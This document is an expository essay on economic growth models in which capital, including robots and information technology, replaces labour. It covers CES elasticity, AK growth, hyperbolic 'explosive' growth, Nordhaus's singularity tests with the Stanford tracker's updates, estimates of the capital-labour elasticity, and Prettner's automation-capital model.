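# Growth models in which capital replaces human capital and growth accelerates

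## Production functions, human capital and the ways an economy can grow

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Economists study it with growth models, small systems of equations that link output to capital (machines and buildings), people, skills and technical knowledge, and describe how these inputs change from year to year. In most growth models, workers use machines. Adding machines raises output per worker by less and less, because saving can increase the number of machines but not the number of workers. In a smaller group of models, capital can do workers' jobs, so output can grow by adding capital alone. Depending on the details, the growth rate then settles at a higher level, rises forever, or rises so fast that output becomes infinite at a date that can be calculated from the equations.

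Most of the difference between these cases comes down to one ratio. Let Y stand for output and K for capital, the stock of machines, buildings and other produced equipment. Suppose that people invest a constant fraction s of output, and that a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out each year. Capital then changes by sY − δK a year, and dividing by K gives

growth rate of capital = s(Y/K) − δ.

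The production function determines whether output per unit of capital, Y/K, falls, stays constant or rises as capital accumulates. Growth from accumulation dies away if Y/K falls, continues at a constant rate if it does not change, and speeds up if it rises.

### Cobb-Douglas and constant-elasticity functions

A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs and the state of technology. Growth models usually assume constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, their survey of models relevant to automation, justify this assumption with a thought experiment in which adding a second earth, with all its labour and capital, would presumably double output. The models also assume competition, under which firms pay each input its marginal product, the extra output from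 one more unit. With constant returns, these payments add up to total output, so income divides into the fraction paid to workers (the labour share) and the fraction paid to owners of capital (the capital share).

The Cobb-Douglas function is the simplest in common use:

Y = K^α (BL)^(1−α).

L is the number of workers, B is the level of technology that multiplies each worker's labour, and α is a number between zero and one. A one percent increase in capital raises output by α percent, and α is also capital's share of income, whatever the quantities of the inputs. Economists usually put α at about one third for rich countries. Then doubling the capital stock while holding labour fixed raises output by 26 percent, and Y/K falls by 37 percent.

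The shares stay constant because of how easily the inputs replace each other in this function. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this ease as the percentage change in the ratio of inputs that firms use when the relative price of the inputs changes by one percent. In the Cobb-Douglas case σ equals one, so if machines become one percent cheaper relative to workers, firms use one percent more machines per worker and the split of spending does not change.

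The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function lets σ take other values. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in 1961, as Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, recounts. With technology levels A for capital and B for labour it reads

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Economists call the inputs gross complements when σ is below one (ρ negative) and gross substitutes when σ is above one (ρ positive). At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes, so output is AK + BL. The capital share is (AK/Y)^ρ.

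The sign of ρ determines whether output can grow without limit when only capital grows. With BL fixed at 1 and σ = 0.5, so that ρ = −1, output is 0.5 when AK is 1, 0.9 when AK is 9 and 0.99 when AK is 99. Output stays below 1 however much capital is added, because production also needs labour, and the capital share falls from a half to one hundredth as AK rises from 1 to 99. With σ = 2, so that ρ = 0.5, output is 4 when AK is 1 and 121 when AK is 100. Output has no ceiling in this case because capital can produce without labour, and Y/K never falls below A. The capital share rises from a half to ten elevenths.

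Trammell and Korinek report that estimates of ρ between capital and labour are substantially negative across various periods and settings. Those estimates describe equipment that workers operated, so they are weaker evidence about automation capital, the machines or software that do a worker's job, which is meant to have a different σ.

### The Solow model

The standard model of growth dates from 1956, when Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* responded to the Harrod-Domar model. In that earlier model, production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions (σ = 0), so the economy balances on a knife-edge between growing unemployment and prolonged inflation. Solow kept the other assumptions but let firms substitute capital for labour. Trevor Swan published the essentials of the same model that year, as Solow himself later pointed out (Dimand and Spencer 2009,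 *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*).

The model joins the saving rule to a production function with diminishing returns. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with labour and technology fixed and BL = 1, output is Y = K^α. If α = 1/3, the saving rate is 24 percent and depreciation is 6 percent, then a capital stock of 1 produces output of 1. Investment is 0.24 and depreciation is 0.06, so capital grows at 18 percent a year. Its growth rate falls to 9 percent when capital reaches 2, 3.5 percent at 4 and zero at 8, where output is 2 and saving and depreciation are both 0.48. If capital starts above 8, it shrinks back to 8 because depreciation exceeds saving.

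A thriftier economy ends up richer but still stops growing. Doubling the saving rate to 48 percent raises the resting level of output by 41 percent, and growth ends again. If the labour force grows at a rate n, the same reasoning applies to capital per worker, which comes to rest at

K/L = [s/(n + δ)]^(1/(1−α)) when B = 1.

Total output then grows at n and output per worker does not grow at all. (Solow measured output net of depreciation, so δ is absent from his version of the formula.)

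Sustained growth in income per person therefore has to come from somewhere other than saving, and in this model the only candidate left is technology. Let B grow at a rate g. Each worker then counts for more every year, "effective labour" BL grows at n + g, and capital can grow at n + g too without running into diminishing returns. Output per worker rises at g indefinitely. Solow's article multiplies the whole of output by the technology factor, and there the effect is larger: technology that improves at 1 percent a year raises output per worker by 1/(1 − α) percent, or 1.5 percent when α is a third, since higher output also brings more investment. (The article prints a lower figure for output growth, which conflicts with its own saving rule. If investment is a fixed fraction of output, output must in the long run grow as fast as capital.)

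The American record fits this reasonably well. Output per hour in US private business grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, attributes 0.1 percentage points of this to a rising ratio of capital to output, 0.3 points to a better-educated and otherwise changed workforce, and 2.0 points to total factor productivity. Total factor productivity is a residual, the growth that the measured inputs leave unexplained, so equating it with technology is an interpretation.

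Solow's result holds only if diminishing returns are strong enough, and his 1956 article includes an exception. With a production function equivalent to the CES case ρ = 0.5, he found that capital per worker rises without limit if people save enough.

### Human capital and AK growth

An economy can also avoid diminishing returns by accumulating the other input. Human capital, H, is the stock of skills and knowledge that makes workers productive, and education and experience add to it. A worker with twice the human capital counts as two workers, so H can grow even when the number of people cannot.

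The simplest model of this kind, which Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin set out in their growth textbook, has one sector and one good. Output is

Y = A K^α H^(1−α),

where A now multiplies the whole function. People can eat the good, turn it into machines or turn it into skills, one unit for one unit, and both stocks wear out at the same rate δ. Someone with a unit to invest compares the two returns. A unit more of physical capital yields αY/K, and a unit more of human capital yields (1 − α)Y/H. As long as one is larger, all investment goes there, which lowers that return and raises the other. Investment in both at once requires

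αY/K = (1 − α)Y/H, and hence K/H = α/(1 − α).

With α = 1/3 the economy holds one unit of machines for every two of skills. An economy that starts with too many machines invests only in education until it reaches that ratio, then stays there.

Once the ratio is fixed, H is a constant multiple of K, namely (1 − α)/α. Substituting this into the production function gives

Y = A [(1 − α)/α]^(1−α) K.

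Output is now proportional to capital. Economists call this AK growth, after the form Y = AK, where A here stands for the whole constant multiplying K. Y/K no longer falls as capital accumulates, so accumulation alone sustains a constant growth rate. If s is the share of output invested in physical and human capital together, the total stock K + H grows at sAα^α(1 − α)^(1−α) − δ. A higher saving rate therefore raises the growth rate permanently, whereas in the Solow model it permanently raises only the level of income.

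Groth (2010) warns in *A note on B & S-style one- and two-sector models with human capital* against mistaking proportional output for constant returns to physical capital alone. The average product of physical capital is the constant in the last formula, but its marginal product is only α times as large, so the interest rate is lower than Y = AK would suggest. Returns are constant when K and H grow together, but adding machines while skills stay unchanged still brings diminishing returns.

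Groth's more basic objection is that skills are not much like machines, because they belong to one person, disappear when that person dies, and cannot be inherited. He prefers models in which education helps people innovate but cannot drive growth on its own. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992) also resisted the AK approach, on empirical grounds. They argued in *A contribution to the empirics of economic growth* that the Solow model fit the cross-country evidence well enough that economists had been too quick to drop it for models with constant or increasing returns to capital.

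These objections weaken the case for human capital as a source of endless growth, but they apply less to machines that take over the worker's part in production, because a firm can own such machines, copy them and leave them to its successors. If capital replaces H in K^α H^(1−α), the exponents on capital sum to one, which again gives AK growth, but without anyone having to accumulate human capital. In several models, the replacement happens only beyond an automation threshold, the level of technology or of capital per worker at which building such machines becomes profitable.

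### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

People use "explosive growth" loosely, for at least three different paths.

The mildest form of acceleration is a single step up to a higher constant growth rate. An AK economy that saves 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year grows at 3 percent a year if A = 0.32. If A rises once, to 0.40, the economy grows at 5 percent a year from then on. The Industrial Revolution was roughly this kind of change. According to Trammell and Korinek, world growth rose from near zero to somewhat over 2 percent a year.

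Growth accelerates, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, only if A keeps improving. If A grows exponentially at a rate g, capital grows at sA − δ and output grows at sA − δ + g. The growth rate of output then rises without bound, but both this rate and output itself are finite at every date because A is. Trammell and Korinek, following Philippe Aghion and co-authors, call this a Type I growth explosion.

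In hyperbolic growth, which they call Type II, the equations give infinite output at a finite date. Here the growth rate depends on the level of output itself:

dY/dt = cY^(1+φ), with c and φ positive.

The growth rate is cY^φ, so a richer economy grows faster, which makes it richer sooner. To solve the equation, gather the terms in Y on one side, Y^(−1−φ) dY = c dt, and integrate both sides from the starting date, when output is Y₀:

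Y^(−φ) = Y₀^(−φ) − φct.

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a definite time. Since cY₀^φ is the initial growth rate, g₀, the solution simplifies to

Y = Y₀ (1 − φg₀t)^(−1/φ),

and output becomes infinite at t = 1/(φg₀). For an economy growing at 3 percent with φ = 0.5 that is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Counting doublings gives the same answer. The first doubling takes 19.5 years. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by the square root of two, so the next takes 13.8 years, the one after that 9.8, and the infinite series of ever-shorter intervals adds up to 66.7 years.

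Each cell in the table gives a path's growth rate in that year (continuously compounded) and its output relative to year 0. In the middle column, A starts at 0.28 and grows at 1 percent a year, so output growth begins at 3 percent.

| Year | Step up to a constant 5% | AK with A growing at 1% a year | Hyperbolic, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5%; 1 | 3%; 1 | 3%; 1 |
| 30 | 5%; 4.5 | 5.4%; 3.5 | 5.5%; 3.3 |
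| 50 | 5%; 12 | 7.5%; 13 | 12%; 16 |
| 60 | 5%; 20 | 8.8%; 29 | 30%; 100 |
| 66 | 5%; 27 | 9.5%; 50 | 300%; 10,000 |
| 100 | 5%; 148 | 15%; 3,100 | no solution |

At year 30 the economy with the one-off step is the richest. The two accelerating economies have almost the same growth rate, and it would be hard to tell from thirty years of data which of them was heading for infinity.

The equation also gives ordinary exponential growth when φ = 0, and growth that fades when φ is negative, as in the Solow model. AK growth is the boundary case, φ = 0. It requires the returns to everything an economy can accumulate to sum to one, and a slightly higher or lower sum changes the long-run outcome altogether, which is one reason to be wary of it. A positive φ requires something beyond constant returns in production, such as machines that also do the research that improves machines.

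No economy will produce an infinite quantity of anything, so at least one of the model's assumptions must fail before the 67 years are up. The saving rate may not hold, factories may take time to build, or some fixed factor (an input such as land that nobody can produce) may start to limit output. Trammell and Korinek also note that physics rules out infinite output, and that it rules out eternal exponential growth too. They take seriously the possibility that an economy follows one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or something else gets in the way. The 67-year figure is also sensitive to φ, which is hard to measure. The same economy would reach infinite output in 333 years with φ = 0.1 and in 33 years with φ = 1.

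An assumption of some growth models may have stopped holding in Western Europe and the United States. Estimates reproduced by Jones show that income per person there grew 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900 and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. One set of models explains this acceleration by a loop in which more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. But population growth in the region fell from 1.01 percent a year in the nineteenth century to 0.76 percent in the twentieth, while incomes were rising faster than before. If the loop did drive the acceleration, better technology had stopped leading to faster population growth.

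### Two regularities

In countries at the technological frontier, modern growth looks steady and exponential. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six "stylized facts", broad patterns that he thought any growth theory should explain. Jones and Romer (2010) restate them. The two that matter most here are that output per worker grows at a sustained rate and that labour and capital take stable shares of national income. The Solow model with growing B reproduces both, and so does a CES function with σ below one, provided that technology multiplies labour and saving keeps pace. Models in which capital replaces workers generally fail to reproduce at least one of the two.

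The first has held up well. On Jones's figures, US income per person grew at around 2 percent a year from 1870 to 2014, rising from about $3,000 to more than $50,000. The rate was 1.76 percent between 1870 and 1929 and 2.23 percent between 1929 and 2007, a small difference for a period that included electrification, the car and the computer. Output per hour, a related but different measure, has grown 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947 (Quartz 2026).

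In the data that Jones uses, the labour share averaged 65.8 percent between 1948 and 2000 and had fallen to 61.3 percent by 2012. A separate official series for the nonfarm business sector shows a lower level and a much larger fall. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) page defines this measure as labour compensation divided by the value of the sector's output. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) reports that it fell from 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

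We would expect the labour share to fall if capital were becoming a gross substitute for labour, but weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory work abroad would also reduce it, and GDN Online lists both alongside automation. The unchanged growth rate makes the fall harder to explain by automation alone, at least if automation means that machines replace workers across the economy and accumulation takes over as the source of growth. Jones's older work on production functions found a difficulty that predates the recent fall, which is that Cobb-Douglas cannot account for the movements in capital shares or the estimates of σ, although it permits steady growth even while equipment keeps getting cheaper.

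## Capital as an easy substitute for labour: from Solow and Pitchford to Nordhaus's tests

An economy can outgrow its dependence on workers even if nobody builds a machine that does a person's whole job. It is enough that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, so that firms short of workers can use more equipment instead and lose little by it. The CES function with a weight a on capital and 1 − a on labour describes this case:

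Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1.

### The floor on the marginal product of capital

Dividing both sides by K gives output per unit of capital:

Y/K = [aA^ρ + (1 − a)(BL/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

If capital accumulates while technology and the workforce stay as they are, BL/K shrinks toward zero. Since ρ is positive, the labour term shrinks with it, and Y/K falls toward A·a^(1/ρ). The marginal product of capital is aA^ρ(Y/K)^(1−ρ). Putting the limiting value of Y/K into this expression gives

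aA^ρ · A^(1−ρ) · a^((1−ρ)/ρ) = A·a^(1/ρ),

so the average and the marginal product of capital approach the same floor and never go below it.

Capital per worker grows at s(Y/K) − δ − n. Because Y/K always stays above the floor, this growth never ends if

s·A·a^(1/ρ) > δ + n.

When the inequality holds, growth slows toward the constant rate sAa^(1/ρ) − δ − n as capital accumulates, and the economy becomes an AK economy. When it fails, capital per worker settles at a constant level, as in the ordinary Solow model. An elasticity above one is therefore necessary but not sufficient for growth through capital accumulation alone, and with a constant A it never makes growth accelerate.

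Solow's 1956 exception used the function (a√K + √L)² and the condition sa² > n, which is the inequality above with A = 1 and δ = 0. John Pitchford extended the result to other elasticities above one in *Growth and the Elasticity of Factor Substitution* (1960). Both took the saving rate as given. Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli, in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth* (1990), let households choose how much to save. They showed that growth can go on for ever with diminishing returns throughout, provided that the marginal product of capital has a floor above depreciation plus the rate at which people discount the future.

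### How far away the threshold is

In an example economy, capital earns a third of income, the capital stock is worth three years of output, people invest 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year and the population is constant. We cannot observe the weight a, but we can observe the capital share, θ. Since θ = a(AK/Y)^ρ, the floor equals θ^(1/ρ)·(Y/K).

If σ = 2, then 1/ρ = 2 and the floor is (1/3)² × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.037. At that floor, investment would be 0.9 percent of the capital stock a year, while depreciation is 5 percent. The productivity of capital, A, would have to rise 5.4-fold before capital could sustain growth by itself. If σ = 1.25, then 1/ρ = 5, the floor is 1/729, and A would have to rise 146-fold.

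| σ | Floor on Y/K today (actual Y/K is 0.33) | Rise in A needed for growth without labour | Rise in AK/BL that takes the capital share from 1/3 to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.000002 | 106,000-fold | 64 trillion-fold |
| 1.25 | 0.0014 | 146-fold | 1.9 million-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.012 | 16-fold | 5,800-fold |
| 2 | 0.037 | 5.4-fold | 324-fold |
| 3 | 0.064 | 3.1-fold | 76-fold |
| Perfect substitutes | 0.11 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |

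A 5.4-fold improvement takes about 85 years at 2 percent a year and 17 years at 10 percent. A 146-fold improvement takes about 250 years at 2 percent and 50 years at 10 percent. An economist who knew only that σ was somewhat above one could say very little about when, or whether, the economy would cross the threshold.

The required rise in A also depends on the saving assumption. With Jones and Manuelli's households, discounting the future at 2 percent a year, the floor has to reach only 7 percent instead of 20 percent, and the required rise in A drops to 1.9-fold for σ = 2 and 51-fold for σ = 1.25. But at that point households would be investing about 71 percent of output just to keep the capital stock intact, which no market economy has done, so I would put more weight on the fixed 25 percent saving rate. Labour's own technology, B, has also been growing. If it keeps growing as fast as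 capital does in this example, 3.3 percent a year, capital has to grow faster than that, and the required rises in A go up to 9-fold and 243-fold.

### When output is roughly proportional to capital

Modellers often replace the CES function with its limit, Y = Aa^(1/ρ)K, because this makes the algebra trivial. True output is θ^(−1/ρ) times this approximation, where θ is capital's share of income. If that share is a third, true output is 9 times the approximation when σ = 2 and 243 times when σ = 1.25.

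The linear approximation improves slowly as AK/BL rises. The ratio of capital's share to labour's is proportional to (AK/BL)^ρ, so raising the capital share from a third to 90 percent means raising that ratio 18-fold, and AK/BL by a factor of 18^(1/ρ). That factor is 324 for σ = 2 and 18⁵, or 1.9 million, for σ = 1.25. At a 90 percent share, output is still 23 percent above the approximation in the first case and 69 percent above it in the second. Getting the error under 10 percent from the same starting point takes a 1,700-fold rise in AK/BL if σ = 2 and a 12 billion-fold rise if σ = 1.25. So for elasticities close to one, the linear formula describes a remote limit and is a poor guide to the path an economy might take towards it.

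### The model with fast-improving information capital

In the calculations so far, A rose once or not at all. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, let it rise every year. He wanted to put into economic terms the computer scientists' idea of a "Singularity", a boundary beyond which improvements in information technology make growth speed up sharply. Drafts circulated from 2015, and he published the article in 2021. The numbers here come from the January 2017 draft, which has the same six tests as the published version.

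His model has one good, a fixed saving rate, and two inputs: information capital, whose productivity A improves at a constant rate h, and everything else, which he treats as labour. Output growth is a weighted average,

growth of Y = θ(h + growth of K) + (1 − θ)n,

and all the drama comes from what happens to the weight θ. If σ is below one, the capital share θ falls to zero and output ends up growing no faster than the population, however quickly computers improve. If σ is exactly one, θ is constant and output per person grows at hθ/(1 − θ), which for h = 10 percent and θ = 1/3 is a steady 5 percent a year. If σ is above one, θ tends to one, output becomes proportional to AK, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially because A does. This is the Type I explosion of the previous section.

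Nordhaus simulated the last case with constant labour, σ = 1.25 and capital-augmenting progress of 10 percent a year, and found that growth "goes off the charts after about 70 years". Output growth passed 20 percent a year, his working definition of the Singularity, at about the time the capital share passed 80 percent.

When the same equations start from the economy in the table above, growth rises from 4.4 percent to 20 percent after about 50 years, when capital earns about 75 percent of income. It passes 40 percent some 15 years later, when the capital share reaches 90 percent. By year 50, A has risen 148-fold, which brings the floor only just to the threshold at which capital could sustain growth without further progress. Output per unit of capital is still four times what the linear approximation gives. If A stopped improving in year 50, growth would drop to about 12 percent and then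 fade almost to nothing. The whole acceleration from 4 to 20 percent therefore happens before the threshold is reached, and it depends on A continuing to improve.

Wages grow surprisingly fast in this model. With B and L constant, they grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output, so at σ = 1.25 they grow 80 percent as fast as output. In Nordhaus's simulation, wage growth reaches 200 percent a year by year 80. Workers' share of output shrinks toward zero, but output grows much faster than the share shrinks. Trammell and Korinek note that wages stagnate only in the extreme case of perfect substitutes, where extra machines don't make workers more productive. Nordhaus adds that average wages could hide a gap between skilled and unskilled workers. If information capital were a perfect substitute for unskilled workers only, their wage would fall with the price of machines while skilled wages rose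 rapidly. If it replaced skilled workers instead, they would move into unskilled jobs, and the outcome would be more equal.

Two of the model's simplifications, the fixed saving rate and the single good, matter less than they seem to. In the 2025 revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek work out how much households would save as returns rise. They find that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration unless people's willingness to shift consumption into the future collapses as they get richer. They also point out, following Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, that capital can drive growth as long as it can replace labour in making capital goods. If consumer goods come from a Cobb-Douglas function, consumption then grows at α times the rate of capital, and the labour share in that sector stays at 1 − α. Fast growth with a stable labour share is therefore possible, but only because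 σ is exactly one in the consumer sector. If σ were below one, labour would hold consumption back.

The treatment of "everything else" as labour is harder to accept. Buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery are produced goods, and they accumulate as output grows. Grouping them with workers makes the slow-growing input look more fixed than it is. It also makes θ the income share of information capital alone, which is much smaller than a third, so the economy starts further from the explosion.

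### Six tests and their results

Nordhaus then asked what an economy on this path would look like in official statistics, and compared the answer with US data, most of it running to 2014 or 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, has since built a monthly tracker on the same idea, *Tracking the economic singularity*. The version updated on 1 July 2026 keeps three of Nordhaus's tests, drops three and adds others, for a total of twelve indicators.

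| What the model predicts | Nordhaus, US data to about 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ is above one | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to estimate consistently |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 100 years from the threshold | Strong evidence |
| The capital-output ratio rises ever faster | Negative | Dropped: direction unclear |
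| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Mild for equipment, strong for software and R&D |
| Mismeasurement hides fast productivity growth | Negative | Dropped for now: no regular data |

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity "is not near". His count of the test results has varied between versions of the paper. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes an early draft in which the data rejected four of six predictions, and the estimates of σ counted separately as further evidence against the model.

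The productivity test fails most clearly. Total factor productivity growth in the United States rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and then fell to 1.0 percent a year between 2000 and 2014. A decade later, it still shows no break from recent levels, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

Nordhaus found the capital share rising by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000. A straight line through the figures since 2000 reaches 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. He thought his measure probably overstated the rise, because it counts everything except labour compensation as capital income, including depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed. Even so, this trend alone would not have ruled out an approaching explosion. In the worked example above, the capital share rises by about 0.65 points a year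 in the first decade, not much faster than the American one did. But the example does not match American growth, because its output is growing at nearly 6 percent a year by the end of the decade.

Nordhaus found that the share of information capital grew mainly in software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and other information-processing equipment fell after 2000. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the equipment share has since recovered to its early-2000s level.

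I have doubts about the capital-output test, as does the Stanford group. Nordhaus expected capital, counted in efficiency units, to rise ever faster relative to output, but found that the overall ratio had fallen slowly since 1960. In his model, the ratio in efficiency units, AK/Y, rises with the capital share but levels off as that share nears 100 percent. The plain ratio, K/Y, falls because each machine produces more and more; in the worked example it falls from 3 to less than 1.2 in 50 years. Official capital statistics adjust for quality to an uncertain extent, so they lie somewhere between AK and K. A slowly falling ratio is therefore weak evidence either way.

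Technology firms tend to object that productivity growth is mismeasured, because statisticians struggle to price changes such as the addition of a camera to a phone. Nordhaus put consumers' purchases of information technology at about 2.5 percent of GDP and supposed that the statistics understate productivity growth in them by 10 percent a year, a figure he regarded as an upper bound. His draft says this would add 0.025 percent a year to aggregate growth, but 10 percent of 2.5 percent is 0.25 percent, which is a quarter of the measured rate and not obviously negligible. His other argument is better. If business computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, the industries that use them would seem to get more output from the same inputs, and their measured productivity would accelerate. He found no such pattern through 2014. Only the computer and electronics industry itself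 stood out, with productivity growth of 8 percent a year.

Nordhaus also looked at consumer spending. If people spent a growing fraction of their income on goods that get cheaper quickly, average growth would rise toward the rate of the fastest sector, but it would not explode. In data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, spending has shifted slightly the other way, which has lowered consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

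In the Stanford column, "strong evidence" means a reading at or above the 95th percentile of simulated outcomes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab fits a trend to each series up to 2019, holds it flat from its 2010 value, and simulates how far the series might have moved from there by chance. A capital share that keeps rising as it did before modern AI will therefore be rated strong, and the Lab itself describes the series as continuing its historical trend. Of the twelve indicators, two are strong, four mild (among them real interest rates and electricity generation) and six neutral, and the Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

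Interest rates are a sensible addition. In the model the return on capital is θ(Y/K), which rises along with A. Nordhaus's equations do not support his draft's claim that the rate of return falls to zero as growth accelerates.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Everything above assumes that σ exceeds one. Most of the evidence is against this, although economists have argued over the value of σ for sixty years.

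Suppose that capital per worker doubles while capital's share of income rises from 33.3 to 36 percent. If technology has helped both inputs equally, the extra capital must have raised capital's share, and the formula for the shares gives σ of about 1.2. But suppose instead that labour's technology B improved more than capital's technology A, so that the ratio B/A rose by a factor of 2.6. Then effective capital became scarcer relative to effective labour, even though capital per worker doubled, and the same data give σ of about 0.7. Nobody observes A and B directly, so the estimate of σ depends on what the economist assumes about them.

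Nordhaus's own estimates of the elasticity of substitution for US business depend on whether he allows a trend in B/A. For 1948 to 2014 he got 1.08 when he assumed no trend and 0.66 when he allowed one. Across periods and methods his estimates run from 0.48 to 1.27, and every estimate that allows a trend is below one. The earlier studies he reviews also disagree. Ernst Berndt found values around 1.2 in 1976, while Robert Chirinko's 2008 survey put the weight of the evidence below one. In 2014 Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, building up from plant-level data, got 0.7 for American manufacturing, and Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman published an estimate of about 1.25.

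People who expect capital to displace labour tend to cite the Karabarbounis and Neiman figure, which Nordhaus also uses in his simulation. It is based on a comparison of countries, in which the labour share tended to fall more where investment goods became cheaper. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, give a reason to distrust that kind of evidence. They collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity from 121 studies and coded 71 features of how researchers had produced each one, to see which features went with high values. The average estimate was 0.9, but publication bias, reliance on variation between countries, and leaving out the equation that links the amount of capital firms use to its cost had all inflated it. Without these problems, the mean elasticity was 0.3.

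Whether σ is 0.9 or 0.3 makes a large difference to how far capital alone can raise output. When σ is below one and labour's share is two thirds, output can rise to at most (2/3)^(1/ρ) times its current level. That ceiling is 38 times current output if σ is 0.9, but only 1.19 times if σ is 0.3, so even unlimited capital would make the country just 19 percent richer. I find the lower figure hard to believe, since it implies that we already have nearly all the useful equipment that present technology allows. An estimate of 0.3 is more plausible as a measure of how firms using existing techniques respond to modest changes in costs.

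Nordhaus also calculated elasticities for information capital, which were mostly above one from 1929 to 2015 but below one for computers and communications equipment since 2000. But he derived them from each asset type's share of the total capital stock, so they measure how readily firms replace other capital with computers, not how readily they replace workers.

### Whether past elasticities are a guide

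The estimates come from a narrow range of experience. Capital per worker has changed by a factor of a few within any data set, while the results about endless growth concern what happens when effective capital per worker is thousands or millions of times higher. The CES function assumes that σ is the same everywhere, and this is an assumption of convenience. A function that growth textbooks use to illustrate Jones and Manuelli's result drops it:

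Y = K^α(BL)^(1−α) + AK.

Some output comes from workers with equipment and some from capital alone. With α = 1/3, the elasticity of substitution is close to 1 when the capital-only part is small and approaches 3 when it is large. If capital alone produces 1 percent of output, σ is 1.02, and no econometric method could tell this economy from a Cobb-Douglas one. Yet it will grow for ever on capital alone if sA > δ + n. Low measured elasticities are what we would see in such an economy right up to the time when the capital-only part began to matter. (The next section takes up models in which firms start building machines that are perfect substitutes for workers only beyond a certain point.)

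Trammell and Korinek take roughly this view. They accept the low estimates as a description of today's economy and ask whether and when AI will change that. Nordhaus, though sceptical about timing, makes the same distinction with an example from aviation. Going from two pilots to one doubles the productivity of pilots, and going from one to none makes it infinite. Steam and electricity multiplied what workers could do, whereas the Singularity would replace the intelligence that makes workers necessary.

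One objection is that machines have been replacing particular workers for two centuries, and each time the remaining work became more valuable. In the nineteenth century, "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once, earned a premium until adding machines eliminated demand for them, but the aggregate elasticity did not rise above one as a result. For AI to be different, it would have to cover nearly everything people do, including, on Nordhaus's list, reading bedtime stories and choosing presidential candidates. Growth models don't provide evidence that σ will jump, because that is a forecast about technology.

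I think the historical estimates deserve a good deal of weight as long as AI is a tool that workers use, but little for systems that can do most jobs unaided. The same goes for the slow past growth of A. Trammell and Korinek explain, drawing on Daron Acemoglu, that when inputs are complements, inventors profit most from making the scarce one, labour, more productive, which is roughly what rich countries have done at about 2 percent a year. Once capital can replace labour, inventors profit more from improving capital. If so, a 146-fold improvement would probably take less than the 250 years implied by 2 percent annual growth in an economy whose σ is already above one, but the argument doesn't explain how σ would rise above one.

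It would be more useful to look at the making of machines by machines, where substitution would matter first by the argument about capital goods. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab measures something close to this. It traces payments through the whole supply chain to calculate how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital. A share of 100 percent would mean a production loop that needs no workers. As of July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share for any industry was below its peak from earlier this century.

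## Robots that do a worker's job: Prettner, Heer and Irmen, and Sasaki

One extra term in the Cobb-Douglas function is enough to describe a machine that does a person's whole job. Let P be the stock of automation capital, counted so that one unit does the work of one person, and let K stand for ordinary capital only, the buildings and equipment that workers use. Output is

Y = K^α(L + P)^(1−α).

Output depends on workers L and robots P only through their sum, L + P, so a robot and a worker are perfect substitutes. Neither replaces ordinary capital K as easily, because the elasticity of substitution σ between K and L + P is one. A self-driving system needs a lorry just as a human driver does.

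### What a robot earns

The idea of automation capital as a third input goes back to a 2011 chapter by Steigum, which is the starting point for Sasaki's *Growth with Automation Capital and Declining Population* (2022). The formula above is the simpler version that Prettner added to the Solow model in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth* (2019). Here a worker and a robot have the same marginal product, (1 − α)[K/(L + P)]^α, which is the wage under competition. More ordinary capital raises the wage, and more robots lower it, just as more workers would. With α = 1/3, doubling L + P by adding one robot per worker cuts wages by 21 percent if K stays the same.

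Prettner assumed that households save a constant fraction of income and put a constant part of those savings into robots and the rest into traditional capital. Both kinds of capital then grow together, and since their exponents sum to one, output can grow indefinitely without technological progress. Growth per person is slower when the population grows faster, because each new worker has to be equipped with capital. Prettner also found the division of savings that maximises long-run growth, and calculated that automation explains about 14 percent of the decline in the US labour share over recent decades.

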